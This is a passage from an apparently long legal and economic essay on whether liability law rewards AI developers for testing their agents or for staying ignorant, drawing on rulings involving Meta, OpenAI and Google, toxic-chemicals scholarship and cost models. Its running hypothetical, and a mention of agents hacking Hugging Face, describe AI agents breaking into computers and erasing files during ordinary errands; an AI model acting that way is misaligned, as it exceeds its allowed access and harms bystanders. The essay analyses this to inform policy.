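Meta already faced federal lawsuits over teenagers' mental health when its lawyers gave this advice. Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed the advice to obscure its liability in those suits, but she did not decide whether it had done so. She rejected the argument that Meta had given up the privilege when an executive publicly denied burying unwelcome research, because the executive had not revealed any legal advice. According to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*, Meta called the discussions routine and appropriate.

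In January 2026, two California courts considered the same four documents and refused to apply the exception. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *In re Meta Platforms, Inc. and Instagram, LLC* (2026), a brief supporting Meta, summarises both rulings. The federal court relied on employees' sworn statements, which Williams had not considered, and noted that the versions from before and after the lawyers' advice still existed. The state court in Los Angeles held that lawyers may confidentially advise a company on the direction of its future research, how to describe it and whether to publish it, provided the company does not destroy evidence or conceal it in litigation.

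The disagreement continued through the summer. In the federal case, a magistrate judge ordered Meta to produce more versions of a disputed slide deck but again refused to apply the exception, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026). In July, the District of Columbia Court of Appeals declined to overturn Williams's orders. MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026) reports that the court would have intervened only if the record "clearly and indisputably" ruled out her conclusion. The court therefore did not have to decide whether it would have reached the same conclusion.

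The California courts' approach is easier to apply, because a judge can more easily check whether evidence still exists than whether a lawyer's advice might have obscured something. But under that approach, a lawyer could advise Developer C not to run the break-in test, and the advice could be kept secret. The stranger could tell the jury that C had not run the test, but could not see the lawyer's reasons.

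### Deleting a result

Developer D saw 12 break-ins in its test and deleted the result. Whether a court can penalise D depends largely on when D deleted it. A party must preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, and failing to do so is spoliation. Before that point, a company can usually delete its own records unless a statute or contract requires it to keep them. In *Arthur Andersen v. United States* (2005), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of an accounting firm that had shredded papers about its client Enron, because the jury instructions had not required proof that the firm knew it was acting wrongly. The Court remarked that companies commonly adopt document policies partly to keep information from others, including the government.

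D deleted its result before the agent had hurt anyone. A California appeals court held in 2023 that the duty to preserve begins when litigation is probable or likely to arise from an event, not when it is a remote possibility. D would argue that no such event had happened yet. The stranger would have a better argument if an employee had written that victims would certainly sue over these numbers, and a much better one if D had deleted the result after the stranger complained.

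OpenAI faced similar arguments about its training data. Judge Stein (2026), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, recounts that the company built two datasets from pirated books, used them to train early models and deleted them in mid-2022, before anyone had sued. Authors who later sued argued that the deletion was spoliation and that OpenAI's legal advice about it should lose its privilege. A magistrate judge ruled that deleting data amid "substantial legal uncertainty" was not enough to trigger the crime-fraud exception to privilege. Stein agreed that the exception did not apply but rejected the magistrate's finding that OpenAI had waived the privilege.

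To keep that advice confidential, OpenAI promised not to argue at trial that it had believed in good faith that its conduct was legal. That argument would have put the lawyers' advice in issue. D would face the same choice if it wanted to tell a jury that its lawyers had approved the deletion. OpenAI recovered versions of both datasets, although the authors say they are incomplete.

Once a duty to preserve exists, Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) sets the sanctions for lost electronic records. It applies only if a party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the information and nobody can restore or replace it. If the loss damages the other side's case, the judge can order whatever is necessary to repair that damage, such as letting the parties present evidence about the deletion. The harshest sanctions require a finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the information,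 and gross carelessness is not enough. With that finding, the judge can tell the jury to presume that the missing record was unfavourable, or decide the whole case against that party.

Google's dispute with the game company Epic shows how routine deletion can become spoliation. Google's system deleted many internal chats after 24 hours by default, and the company let employees decide which to save even after it had a duty to preserve evidence. In 2023 the judge told jurors they could infer that the lost chats would have been unfavourable to Google. An AI developer that routinely deletes its monitoring logs runs the same risk if it doesn't stop the deletion when a victim complains.

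Legal duties to keep records still leave a developer some freedom to delete them. SB 53 requires large developers to keep unredacted copies of certain published documents, but not every test result behind them. Under the official notes to Rule 37(e), breaking some other record-keeping rule does not automatically breach the duty to preserve evidence for a particular lawsuit. But destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation can be a crime even before the investigation begins.

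Deleting a test result may not help D much, even if the court imposes no sanctions. The engineer who ran the test can testify about it, and the jury might conclude that D deleted the result because it understood how serious it was.

### Choosing not to know

Developer C has no result to withhold or delete, but it can't escape negligence liability just by proving that nobody there knew about the break-ins. Under the products Restatement, as in *Borel*, a manufacturer must reasonably test a product before selling it, and courts treat it as knowing whatever those tests would have revealed. How much testing is reasonable depends on the likelihood and severity of the danger and the cost of looking for it. A few hundred simulated errands would cost little compared with developing an agent, and after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, C could hardly argue that it had no reason to run them.

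Such constructive knowledge is enough for negligence but generally not for punitive damages. A plaintiff may be able to use wilful blindness instead. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a Hong Kong manufacturer copied a French company's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to search for relevant patents without mentioning the copying. The Supreme Court treated the manufacturer as if it had known about the French company's US patent. Under the Court's test, which requires more than recklessness, a defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it.

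*Global-Tech* was a patent case, and state courts apply their own tests for punitive damages. But its distinction between carelessness and wilful blindness would matter for C. If nobody at C had ever thought of agents breaking into computers, the company might have been careless but was not wilfully blind. Suppose instead that an engineer had seen the agent guess a password and proposed a test, and the manager had replied, "I'd rather not have that number in our files." A jury could well find that the manager believed the agent had this tendency and deliberately avoided confirming it.

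The stranger would need that reply, or a witness to it. If the manager had skipped the test on a lawyer's advice, the Los Angeles ruling on Meta's research suggests that their exchange would stay privileged. Wilful blindness may therefore be hardest to prove against companies that ask their lawyers before deciding what to study.

### Inferring fault from what the agent did

Sometimes a plaintiff can reach a jury without evidence of what the company did wrong. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand, and she could not show how the bottler had been careless. California's supreme court let the jury infer negligence from the accident itself. This doctrine, called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), applies to accidents that usually happen because someone was negligent. A similar rule in products liability law lets juries infer a defect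 from some malfunctions.

The inference is weaker for AI agents because a careful developer's agent may also misbehave. Suppose half of all errands go to agents with a filter like A's and half to agents without one. Agents with the filter break into 3 machines per 1,000 errands, and agents without it break into 12. A filter would then have prevented 9 of every 15 break-ins, or 60 percent, so negligence is the more likely explanation. If filtered agents handled 80 percent of errands, the share of preventable break-ins would fall to 37.5 percent. The stranger would not need these averages if other evidence showed that C had no filter.

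Ramakrishnan's proposed malfunction rule for negligence would not depend on such calculations. It would apply if a model did something closely analogous to an intentional tort or crime, or clearly violated legitimate expectations of safe performance. Breaking into a computer and erasing a family's files would almost certainly qualify. A could defend itself with its test report and filter, while C would have no comparable evidence of care. The rule would give C a reason to test, but American courts have not yet adopted it for AI.

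### Disclosure and presumptions in the EU

The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives claimants similar help by statute. Article 9 limits disclosure orders to relevant evidence at the defendant's disposal, but under the directive's recitals this can include documents the defendant has to create by compiling or classifying evidence it already has. A court could therefore order C to compile its logs of break-ins, but the recital does not require C to run a new test.

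If a manufacturer fails to comply with a disclosure order, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective. The manufacturer can rebut this presumption, but the claimant does not have to prove that the manufacturer hid the evidence deliberately, whereas an American plaintiff would for the harshest sanctions under Rule 37(e). The outcome is less clear for Developer D, whose test result was deleted before the claim began. National courts would have to decide whether the deletion counts against it.

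The presumption for obvious malfunctions may help the stranger more, because it does not depend on documents. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes during foreseeable use. An agent that breaks into a computer while doing a harmless task seems comparable, although C might dispute whether the malfunction was obvious. The stranger could then also rely on Article 10's presumption about technical complexity. According to the recitals, a court may decide that a causal link is excessively difficult for the claimant to prove if doing so would require explaining how an AI system works internally. The claimant must still show that the defect or the causal link is likely.

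The directive does not require proof of fault, so the stranger would not have to show that C should have tested. C's lack of records could hurt it, because it would have little evidence to rebut a presumption. C might still raise the development-risk defence, but a company that never tested would struggle to prove that nobody could have discovered the danger.

### Proving what the missing test would have found

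In an American negligence case, the stranger must still prove that C's failure to test caused the damage. A California appeals court applied this requirement strictly in *Valentine v. Baxter Healthcare* (1999), where the plaintiff argued that a manufacturer of silicone breast implants had a separate duty to run long-term tests. The court refused to impose liability when causation would depend on "the unknown outcome of testing that was not done". The duty to test therefore mattered only as part of the manufacturer's duties to design the product carefully and warn of its dangers.

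For C, the result might depend on how large a test reasonable care required. Assume that C's agent broke into 12 machines per 1,000 errands, that even one break-in during the test would have alerted C, and that a filter would have stopped 9 of every 12 break-ins. C might claim that it would have ignored the warning, so the table shows the chance that testing would have saved the stranger's computer under two assumptions about C's response.

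| Errands in the test | Chance of finding a break-in | Chance of preventing the damage if C had an 80 percent chance of responding | Chance of preventing the damage if C would certainly have responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45% | 27% | 34% |
| 100 | 70% | 42% | 53% |
| 250 | 95% | 57% | 71% |

The stranger must show a probability of more than 50 percent. With a test of 100 errands, the outcome depends on whether the court assumes that C would have responded carefully. There is a good argument for assuming so, because C should not benefit from saying that it would have been careless again. The House of Lords accepted that principle in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), a British case about a doctor who had failed to attend a sick child.

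A court could also make C prove that testing would not have helped. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a motel pool. California law required the motel to provide a lifeguard or post a warning sign, and it had done neither. Nobody saw what happened. California's supreme court shifted the burden of proof on causation to the motel's owners, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness. The stranger could argue that C's failure to test likewise removed the evidence needed to prove causation. The analogy would be stronger if a statute had required C to run the test.

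Unlike the plaintiff in *Valentine*, the stranger might be able to run the missing test. If C still has the model and tools it released, an expert could give the agent 1,000 simulated errands and count the break-ins. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) warn in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* that a developer may have updated or retired the model by then, and that plaintiffs often lack the computing power and expertise to examine one. Courts may also refuse access. The paper identifies 24 proceedings in which parties disputed access to the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence. Courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of them.

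The stranger could ask for less access than that. Cen and colleagues argue that one kind of access can often replace another, and an expert could run the agent and count break-ins without seeing its code or weights. C would still object that the expert knew what to look for. An expert designing a test after the accident might include a locked folder just like the stranger's, but the stranger has to prove what a reasonable developer's test would have found before release.

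## When liability rewards testing and when it rewards ignorance

A developer that never tests its agent for break-ins saves the cost of testing and leaves plaintiffs with less evidence, but it loses the chance to fix the agent before it hurts anyone. Whether skipping the test is cheaper depends largely on how a test record changes the developer's chance of losing in court.

### A model of the decision to test

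A simple calculation shows how the incentives work. All the numbers are illustrative, and all amounts are in millions of dollars.

Suppose a new agent has a dangerous tendency with probability p = 0.1. An agent with the tendency will cause harm of H = 100 if the developer releases it unrepaired. A test costs t = 1 and always reveals the tendency. A partial repair costs c = 10 and reduces the harm to h = 20.

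If the developer has not tested, its victims have little evidence, and their chance of winning in court is q0 = 0.3. If it has tested and repaired the agent, the record is evidence of care, but it also shows what the developer knew and what its agent tends to do. Suppose the second effect is stronger, so that the victims' chance of winning rises to q2 = 0.6. The developer's expected costs are then:

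- Not testing: p × q0 × H = 0.1 × 0.3 × 100 = 3.0
- Testing, and repairing if necessary: t + p × (c + q2 × h) = 1 + 0.1 × (10 + 12) = 3.2

The developer saves 0.2 by not testing. Society bears the harm whether or not the victims win, so its expected cost is 10 without the test and 1 + 0.1 × (10 + 20) = 4 with it. The developer therefore skips a test that would leave society better off by 6.

Testing would become the cheaper choice if either q0 rose above 0.32, meaning that victims won slightly more often against developers that had not tested, or q2 fell below 0.5, meaning that a repair gave better protection in court. If the record made no difference, and victims won 30 percent of the time with or without it, testing would cost the developer 2.6. In this example, then, the record's legal effect makes not testing cheaper. But the decision is close only because an untested developer expects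 to pay for less than a third of the harm it causes.

The incentives are very different once a developer has tested the agent and found the tendency. Repairing the agent now costs 10 + 0.6 × 20 = 22. Suppose that if the developer does nothing, victims win 80 percent of the time and punitive damages double the award. Doing nothing then costs 0.8 × 200 = 160. Even if the developer could delete the result so completely that the victims' chance of winning fell back to 30 percent, releasing the unrepaired agent would cost 30, which is still more than repairing it. Liability therefore gives the developer a strong reason to act on a bad result, but it can fail to encourage testing in the first place.

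### Strict liability in the model

Strict liability seems to solve the problem. If the developer always had to pay for the harm its agent caused, q0 and q2 would both equal 1, so not testing would cost the developer 10 and testing would cost it 4, the same as they would cost society.

But victims still have to prove causation under strict liability, and a test record can help them prove it. Suppose they can always do so with a record but only 35 percent of the time without one. Not testing would then cost the developer 3.5 and testing would cost 4, so it would again prefer not to test. It would test only if victims without a record could prove causation more than 40 percent of the time.

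| Assumption | Cost of not testing | Cost of testing and repairing | Cheaper for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 3.0 | 3.2 | Not testing |
| Victims win more often when there is no record (q0 = 0.4) | 4.0 | 3.2 | Testing |
| A repair gives better protection in court (q2 = 0.4) | 3.0 | 2.8 | Testing |
| Strict liability, causation always proved | 10.0 | 4.0 | Testing |
| Strict liability, causation proved 35 percent of the time without a record and always with one | 3.5 | 4.0 | Not testing |

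Even if the record had no effect on proof, a strictly liable developer would skip the test if fewer than a quarter of victims could prove causation. It would then pay for too little of the harm to justify the cost of the test and repair.

### What the model leaves out

The model counts only the costs of testing, repairs and lawsuits, and including reputation could easily change the result. If an unrepaired incident cost the developer over $2 million more in lost business than a repaired one, testing would be cheaper. But reputation can also discourage testing, because customers may leave when a company publishes a bad result. Ramakrishnan thinks that market pressure accounts for much of companies' reluctance to investigate their own products, and that the prospect of lawsuits adds to it.

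Regulation could also close the gap. If the law required the test, a $1 million fine would be enough in this example as long as the developer thought it had more than a 20 percent chance of paying it. But if every other amount in the model were 100 times larger, the gap would be $20 million, and a $1 million fine would not cover it.

Some developers would test because they do not want to hurt people. Ramakrishnan warns against assuming that frontier developers act only out of narrow self-interest, but thinks it equally unwise to assume that they are much more altruistic than other makers of dangerous products.

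Insolvency weakens the incentive to test, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The developer can choose among three safety programmes. The last two columns add each programme's cost to the expected loss, in millions of dollars, assuming the developer is strictly liable and loses all its assets if the catastrophe happens.

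| Safety programme | Remaining risk of catastrophe | Total cost to the developer | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1 percent | 60 | 2,010 |
| $50 million | 0.5 percent | 75 | 1,050 |
| $200 million | 0.1 percent | 205 | 400 |

The $200 million programme is best for society, but the developer would choose the $10 million one. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better here, because a developer that takes more care is more likely to persuade a jury that it owes nothing. On these numbers, that could make the $50 million programme worthwhile for the developer, but it would not justify the $200 million one, which costs more than the developer's entire expected loss under the cheapest programme.

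In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) identifies other reasons why frontier developers may take too little care. They are racing for market share, many of their founders are overconfident, and a company that expects a government bailout has less to fear from a disaster. Safety research also benefits competitors that did not pay for it.

### How liability affects the value of information

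Steven Shavell, the economist who argued that compliance with regulation should not end liability, was one of the first to study whether liability encourages companies to learn about risks. His *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992) compared strict liability with several versions of negligence. It found that strict liability leads companies to gather the right amount of information and take the right amount of care, according to Bajtelsmit and Thistle's *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (2014). This is because a company that pays for all the harm it causes benefits from information exactly as much as society does.

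Shavell found that a company's incentive to investigate a danger under negligence depends on whether courts examine only the precautions it took or also whether it should have investigated. In a separate 1992 article, Shavell and Louis Kaplow argued that negligence can encourage too much investigation, because a company that takes due care does not pay for the harm that remains.

In the break-in model, suppose courts never make mistakes and hold a developer liable whenever it fails to repair a dangerous agent, even if it did not know about the danger. A developer that tests and repairs is then never liable. If the test cost 8 instead of 1, the developer would still test, because testing would cost it 8 + 0.1 × 10 = 9 and not testing would cost it 10. But the test would be wasteful, because society would pay 8 + 0.1 × (10 + 20) = 11 with it and only 10 without it. If courts also considered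 whether a test was worth its cost, they would excuse the developer for skipping this one.

These results suggest that liability may give companies enough reason to test, or even too much. The model's original numbers lead to the opposite conclusion because they are not based on the assumption that victims can prove their cases. The later debate centres on this difference in assumptions.

Insurance can also discourage people from investigating their risks. Bajtelsmit and Thistle study risk-averse people and companies that do not know whether their activity would cause large or small damage. Finding out helps them choose the right precautions. But someone who remains ignorant can buy insurance priced for the average risk, while someone who investigates may learn they are in the expensive group. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that this possibility, which they call classification risk, can make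 information harmful on balance to the person who has it, even when the information is free.

This effect probably matters less for the largest AI developers. Trout notes that companies are typically risk-neutral, meaning they care about the average outcome, not how much it varies. A start-up that one large claim could ruin would have more reason to prefer the average premium.

Insurers can also encourage testing, for example by auditing a company or refusing to insure an untested agent. Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, thinks insurers could make frontier AI considerably safer, especially by reducing the risk of catastrophic accidents that harm people other than customers. But Trout expects this to happen only if governments introduce a carefully designed insurance requirement. Critics of relying on insurers have found cases in which insurers encouraged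 policyholders to hide information or to follow checklists merely to avoid liability.

### Toxic products

The best-known legal argument that liability rewards ignorance concerns chemicals. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, reports that more than 80 percent of the chemicals in commerce had no available toxicity research, and partly blames tort law.

A person who sues over a cancer that developed decades after exposure to a chemical has the burden of presenting scientific evidence that the chemical can cause that illness. If nobody has studied the chemical, the case usually fails. The manufacturer is in the best position to do the research, but if it does none, it will probably never have to pay, because plaintiffs and government laboratories rarely have the money or time to do it themselves. By 1987 the US government had tested only 308 of the 594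 substances its agencies had nominated for studies of cancer in animals.

A manufacturer that does the research takes a greater legal risk. If it finds a danger, it may have produced the evidence that plaintiffs lacked. If it finds nothing, the state-of-the-art defence may still fail, because some states do not accept it and a jury elsewhere may decide that the research fell slightly short of what the law required. Wagner describes the result as immunity for ignorance and a penalty for knowledge. In the model, q0 is close to zero for slow-acting chemicals, and a study can only raise the manufacturer's expected liability.

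Wagner also criticises Shavell's 1992 article for assuming that plaintiffs can get their evidence elsewhere. If they cannot, a strictly liable manufacturer may still avoid paying damages by not doing research. The criticism seems fair, because plaintiffs who no longer have to prove carelessness still need studies to prove causation.

Margaret Berger made a similar argument about toxic products the same year in *Eliminating General Causation*. Ramakrishnan cites Berger to explain why testing a product and publishing the results can be against a company's interests. Berger proposed that people harmed by companies that had neglected such research should no longer have to prove that the substance could cause their illness.

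Testing is expensive, and a manufacturer might skip it even if it never expected a lawsuit, so the shortage of studies does not by itself show that liability is the cause. Wagner cites figures from the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, that suggest regulation has a large effect on testing. There was enough information to assess, at least partially, the health hazards of 94 percent of pesticides, 92 percent of drugs and 95 percent of food additives, but only about 10 percent of unregulated chemicals. Companies that must test a product before selling it generally do so, even though plaintiffs may later use the results.

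Regulation can also discourage research if it requires companies to report what they know but not to find out. Under the US law on toxic substances at the time, a manufacturer that reported a danger could expect demands for more tests or restrictions on its product, while one that had done no studies had nothing to report. Only about 17 percent of the notices that companies filed for new chemicals contained any information on long-term safety. Wagner (2004) extended this criticism to regulation in general, arguing that existing laws penalise companies that assess the harm they may cause.

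Wagner limits the 1997 argument to harm that appears long after exposure and has many possible causes. When a product injures someone immediately, or causes a very rare disease associated with one substance, the victim can usually prove causation without the manufacturer's research. The case of the agent that erased a family's files is similar, because the victims knew about the damage at once and might be able to identify the agent from computer logs. Harm to a chatbot user's mental health is closer to harm from a slow-acting chemical, because it may develop over months and have other causes.

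AI is also easier to study than chemicals. Wagner cites a calculation that showing with 95 percent confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one in a million animals would take six million rodents, half of them as a comparison group. Scientists also cannot test a suspected poison on people. An AI developer can run millions of simulated errands without endangering anyone, although its agent may behave differently in real use. More of the uncertainty about AI is therefore what Wagner calls preventable, meaning that a company could reduce it by doing more research. This makes ignorance harder to excuse and means that an outside expert with access to the agent can sometimes produce the missing evidence.

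### Companies that police themselves

A company that looks for wrongdoing among its own employees faces a similar problem. Under US law, it can be criminally liable for crimes that employees commit in the course of their work. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, points out that internal policing lowers the company's expected fines by deterring some crimes, but raises them by making the authorities more likely to learn about the rest. If the second effect is stronger, a company can reduce its expected fines by policing less.

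Suppose a company's employees commit ten crimes a year when nobody monitors them, and the authorities discover 10 percent. If the fine is $5 million per discovered crime, the company expects to pay $5 million a year. If it monitors its employees, they commit only six crimes, but its records help the authorities discover 30 percent of them. The expected fines rise to $9 million a year, even though the company has prevented four crimes.

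A developer that monitors its agents after release could face the same problem. Monitoring lets it stop some incidents, but its logs also help victims prove the ones it doesn't stop. SB 53 strengthens the parallel because its reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident.

According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion*, Arlen opposes a corporate compliance defence, which would exempt companies with good compliance programmes from liability. In the model, if testing and a partial repair completely protected the developer from liability, its expected cost would fall to 2 and it would test. One drawback is that it would then have no financial reason to reduce the remaining harm of 20, even if a better repair were cheap.

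Arlen's *Corporate Criminal Liability* (2012) argues that deterring corporate crime generally requires holding both the company and the responsible individuals liable. This matters for testing because the person who decides against a test may not face the consequences. Wagner cites research suggesting that managers who put off safety problems can expect a promotion, perhaps at another company, before the consequences appear. Managers at AI developers may have less time to move on, since an agent can cause damage within weeks of release.

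### Compulsory disclosure

A disclosure rule like SB 53's makes more of a company's knowledge public, but it may also lead the company to learn less. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) modeled when the second effect is stronger.

In their model, each company sells a different product and does not know how much harm the product will cause, but can pay to find out. Consumers then decide whether to buy based on what the company has told them, so good news increases sales and bad news reduces them.

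In the model, companies publish good results and hide bad ones if disclosure is voluntary. Consumers know that a silent company may not have tested, so they don't assume it has something to hide. If they did, even companies with mediocre results would have to publish them. Companies can therefore test in the hope of good news and say nothing if the news is bad. Compulsory disclosure removes that option, so fewer companies test.

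Suppose 50 of 100 companies would test under voluntary disclosure but only 20 under compulsory disclosure, and half of all tests give bad results. Consumers would see 25 good results and no bad ones under the voluntary rule, and 10 of each under the compulsory rule. The better rule depends on whether people gain more from learning about 15 more safe products or from avoiding 10 dangerous ones. Polinsky and Shavell prove that, with the cost of the extra testing included, either rule can be better for society.

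The same is true under negligence, because in the model companies take due care and consumers bear whatever harm remains. Under strict liability, the two disclosure rules have the same effect. Consumers know they will receive compensation, so they do not need information about risk, and companies include the expected harm in their prices.

Secrecy has a similar benefit in the break-in model. If the developer could repair the agent and keep the test record out of court, so that victims still won only 30 percent of the time, testing would cost it 2.6 instead of 3.2. The developer would then test, and after a bad result, repairing the agent would still be cheaper than releasing it unrepaired. This benefit is the best argument for legal privileges that protect safety research, but neither victims nor other developers would learn what the test had found.

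Polinsky and Shavell's results apply only loosely to frontier AI, for two reasons. The victims in their model are customers, who can avoid a dangerous product by not buying it, but the stranger in the break-in example never chose to use the agent. A warning to customers protects strangers only if customers or officials act on it. Polinsky and Shavell also assume that strict liability compensates victims perfectly, so they do not consider a company that avoids testing to make causation harder to prove.

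They accept that compulsory disclosure would be clearly better if the government could also make companies do the right amount of testing. But regulators rarely know what to require. US rules require manufacturers to test bicycle brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds but not for a heavier one, and to test mattresses against a flame for 30 minutes but not for the toxicity of the smoke. SB 53 mostly avoids such detailed requirements by letting developers describe their own assessments. Developers can therefore use better tests as the science improves, but they can also omit a test whose result they would rather not publish.

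### Why the problem may be worse for frontier AI

Ramakrishnan accepts that liability discourages investigation in many industries, but finds this "distinctively troubling" for frontier AI. Most of the expertise is inside the companies that build the models. He cites an estimate that industry produced more than 90 percent of notable frontier models in 2025. Outside evaluators often need the developers' permission to examine a model, and many of them used to work for those developers and may still own shares in them. If a developer decides not to study a danger, nobody else may be able to study it properly.

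AI's worst dangers are also the least understood. Scientists already knew a good deal about fuel fires when Ford designed the Pinto, but they know much less about whether an AI system might evade human control or how much it could help someone make a biological weapon. Ramakrishnan thinks gathering evidence about these risks is plausibly the most urgent task in governing frontier AI, so a legal system that discourages that work does more damage here than in an industry with familiar dangers.

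His third reason is that makers of cars, chemicals and consumer goods face regulators who can demand tests or order recalls, while AI developers have no comparable regulator. This was too strong when he published the article in 2026, because SB 53, which he mentions in a footnote, and the EU's AI Act already applied to frontier developers. But his point still partly holds in the United States, where developers mostly decide which tests to run.

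Ramakrishnan concludes that strict liability would not remove a developer's incentive to stay ignorant of dangers, but would make it worse in one respect and better in another. Evidence that a company knew of a danger could still lead to punitive damages or persuade a jury to award more for pain and suffering. Evidence of causation would also hurt a strictly liable developer more, since the plaintiff would need to prove little else. Under negligence, a developer that avoids creating such evidence risks looking careless.

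The problem is probably smaller than he suggests, because developers need many of the same tests for commercial purposes. A company selling an agent to businesses must know whether it completes errands reliably, and customers will not tolerate one that breaks into their suppliers' computers. In the model, a commercial benefit of more than $200,000 would make the test worthwhile.

A developer also cannot count on ignorance to protect it in court, because it has a duty to test. Once other companies have described a danger, a breach of that duty is easier to prove, which raises q0. In the model, q0 only has to rise from 0.30 to just over 0.32.

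Lawsuits can uncover information as well as discourage companies from gathering it. Ramakrishnan himself cites research by Conor Dwyer Reynolds showing that private lawyers' investigations have helped trigger car recalls. If a developer expects victims' lawyers to examine its agent, it has less to gain from leaving the agent unexamined.

These replies work better for familiar dangers than for new ones. Break-ins are now a publicly known risk, the damage is usually visible, and a basic test is cheap. For a danger that nobody has yet described, customers are not asking for a test, no competitor has set an example, and a court may decide that a reasonable developer would not have looked. If q0 is only 0.1 for such a danger, not testing would cost the developer 1.0, while testing and repairing would cost 2.0 even if the law gave complete immunity to any developer that did both. Protecting the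 developer's records would then not be enough to make it test, and someone else would have to require the test or help pay for it.

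## How companies have behaved when findings could be used against them

Regulators and economists have collected some figures on how companies in older industries handled findings that an opponent might use against them. Most of the figures measure whether companies reported what they had found, which is easier to observe than whether they looked at all. Only some help distinguish the effect of fearing lawsuits from the effect of fearing fines.

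### Late reports on dangerous chemicals

Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act, a company that obtains evidence that its chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment must tell the EPA immediately. By 1991 the agency had concluded from several enforcement cases that some companies were not reporting such evidence. A company might find tumours in an animal study, weigh them against other evidence and decide the study was not worth reporting. The law allowed a fine of up to $25,000 for each day a report was late, so reporting a study a year late could in theory cost a company about $9 million. Some companies complained that the agency's high penalties discouraged them from searching their files for old studies.

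EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) offered companies a one-time deal. A company that registered had to audit its files and pay $15,000 for each late study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to a total of $1 million. A company with only animal studies would reach that limit at its 167th late study and pay nothing for any more. EPA said it intended to pursue violations by companies that did not register.

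According to EPA's *Supporting Statement for a Request for OMB Review*, 123 companies joined the programme and submitted about 10,500 reports as a result, or 85 per company. That was more than half of the 19,250 reports of this kind that EPA received between January 1977 and November 2013. At the ordinary rate of about 240 a year, EPA would have taken 44 years to receive that many.

These companies had done thousands of studies and not reported them, whereas Wagner argued that manufacturers of toxic products avoid doing research. The deal settled only the government's claims over late reporting. An injured worker could still sue, and could look for evidence in the agency's public files, which contain whatever a company has not claimed as confidential. The companies came forward anyway, which suggests that the fines had held them back more than the prospect of lawsuits.

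The programme combined a discount with a threat, and the agency had no comparison group, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The number of reports also doesn't show how many revealed a serious danger. But according to the EPA, many companies reporting under this law have said they warned workers, changed labels or stopped making a product because of their findings.

### Laws that keep environmental audits secret

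In an environmental audit, a company checks whether its own plant complies with environmental law. In the 1990s, more than 20 American states passed laws to encourage such audits. Privilege laws keep the audit documents from regulators, courts and the public. Immunity laws waive penalties for violations that a company finds in an audit and reports. If the fear of creating evidence discourages companies from auditing, these laws should have led to more audits.

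The National Conference of State Legislatures surveyed 988 manufacturing plants, and Stoner and Miller (1999) report the results in *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws*. Some plants were in states with a privilege or immunity law, some were in states with only an official policy on audits, and others were in states with neither. The last row of the table is calculated from the rows above it.

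| | Privilege or immunity law | Policy only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants that did audits | 78% | 82% | 80% |
| The same figure four years earlier | 74% | 76% | 73% |
| Auditing plants that had ever reported a violation they found | 28% | 29% | 29% |
| Non-auditing plants that called the fear of legal use a very important reason | 47% | 36% | 57% |
| Those plants as a share of all plants | 10% | 6% | 11% |

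The laws had no detectable effect on auditing or reporting. Among plants that knew their state had such a law, 62 percent thought it had not affected their audit programme at all.

The survey still offers some evidence that plants avoided audits for fear that the findings would be used against them. In states with no protection, about one plant in nine did no audits and said a very important reason was that an audit report might be used in an enforcement action or lawsuit. But the figure was almost as high in states that had passed a law to remove that fear. Managers may not have trusted the laws, which generally do not bind federal regulators or federal courts. Stoner and Miller think the fear had little basis, because the EPA had rarely used audits in enforcement.

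Both of them worked for the EPA, which had opposed these laws for years. The EPA paid for the survey but did not write the questions. Only 41 percent of the plants approached took part, and plants with something to hide may have been less willing to answer.

*Fostering Regulatory Compliance* (Khanna and Diah, 2011) used compliance records and reached a similar conclusion about auditing. It studied plants owned by S&P 500 companies and found that neither privilege nor immunity had a statistically significant effect on whether they audited. Plants in the sample audited more if their company had been inspected before or faced a greater threat of liability under Superfund, the federal programme that makes companies pay to clean up contaminated land. However, Superfund liability differs from a lawsuit by an injured person because a company usually owes the clean-up costs whether or not it knew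 about the contamination, and knowing early can make the clean-up cheaper.

Researchers disagree about whether secrecy made plants cleaner. Khanna and Diah found that privilege laws went with worse compliance with the Clean Air Act. Stafford (2005), in *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*, found the reverse for hazardous waste, using inspection records for about 9,500 facilities from 1992 to 2001. For a typical facility with a 21 percent chance of violating the rules in a given year, Stafford estimated these changes:

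- the EPA's own policy of reducing penalties for self-reported violations lowered the chance by 3 percentage points;
- a state privilege law lowered it by another 3;
- a state immunity law raised it by 1;
- a state policy of leniency for any self-reported violation, with or without an audit, lowered it by 4.

Stafford had no data on audits and so could not test whether privilege worked by encouraging them. The laws also coincided with changes in how often officials inspected, which Stafford tried to correct for. The two studies cover different pollution rules and groups of companies, and either difference could explain why their results disagree.

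### Self-reporting and the threat of inspection

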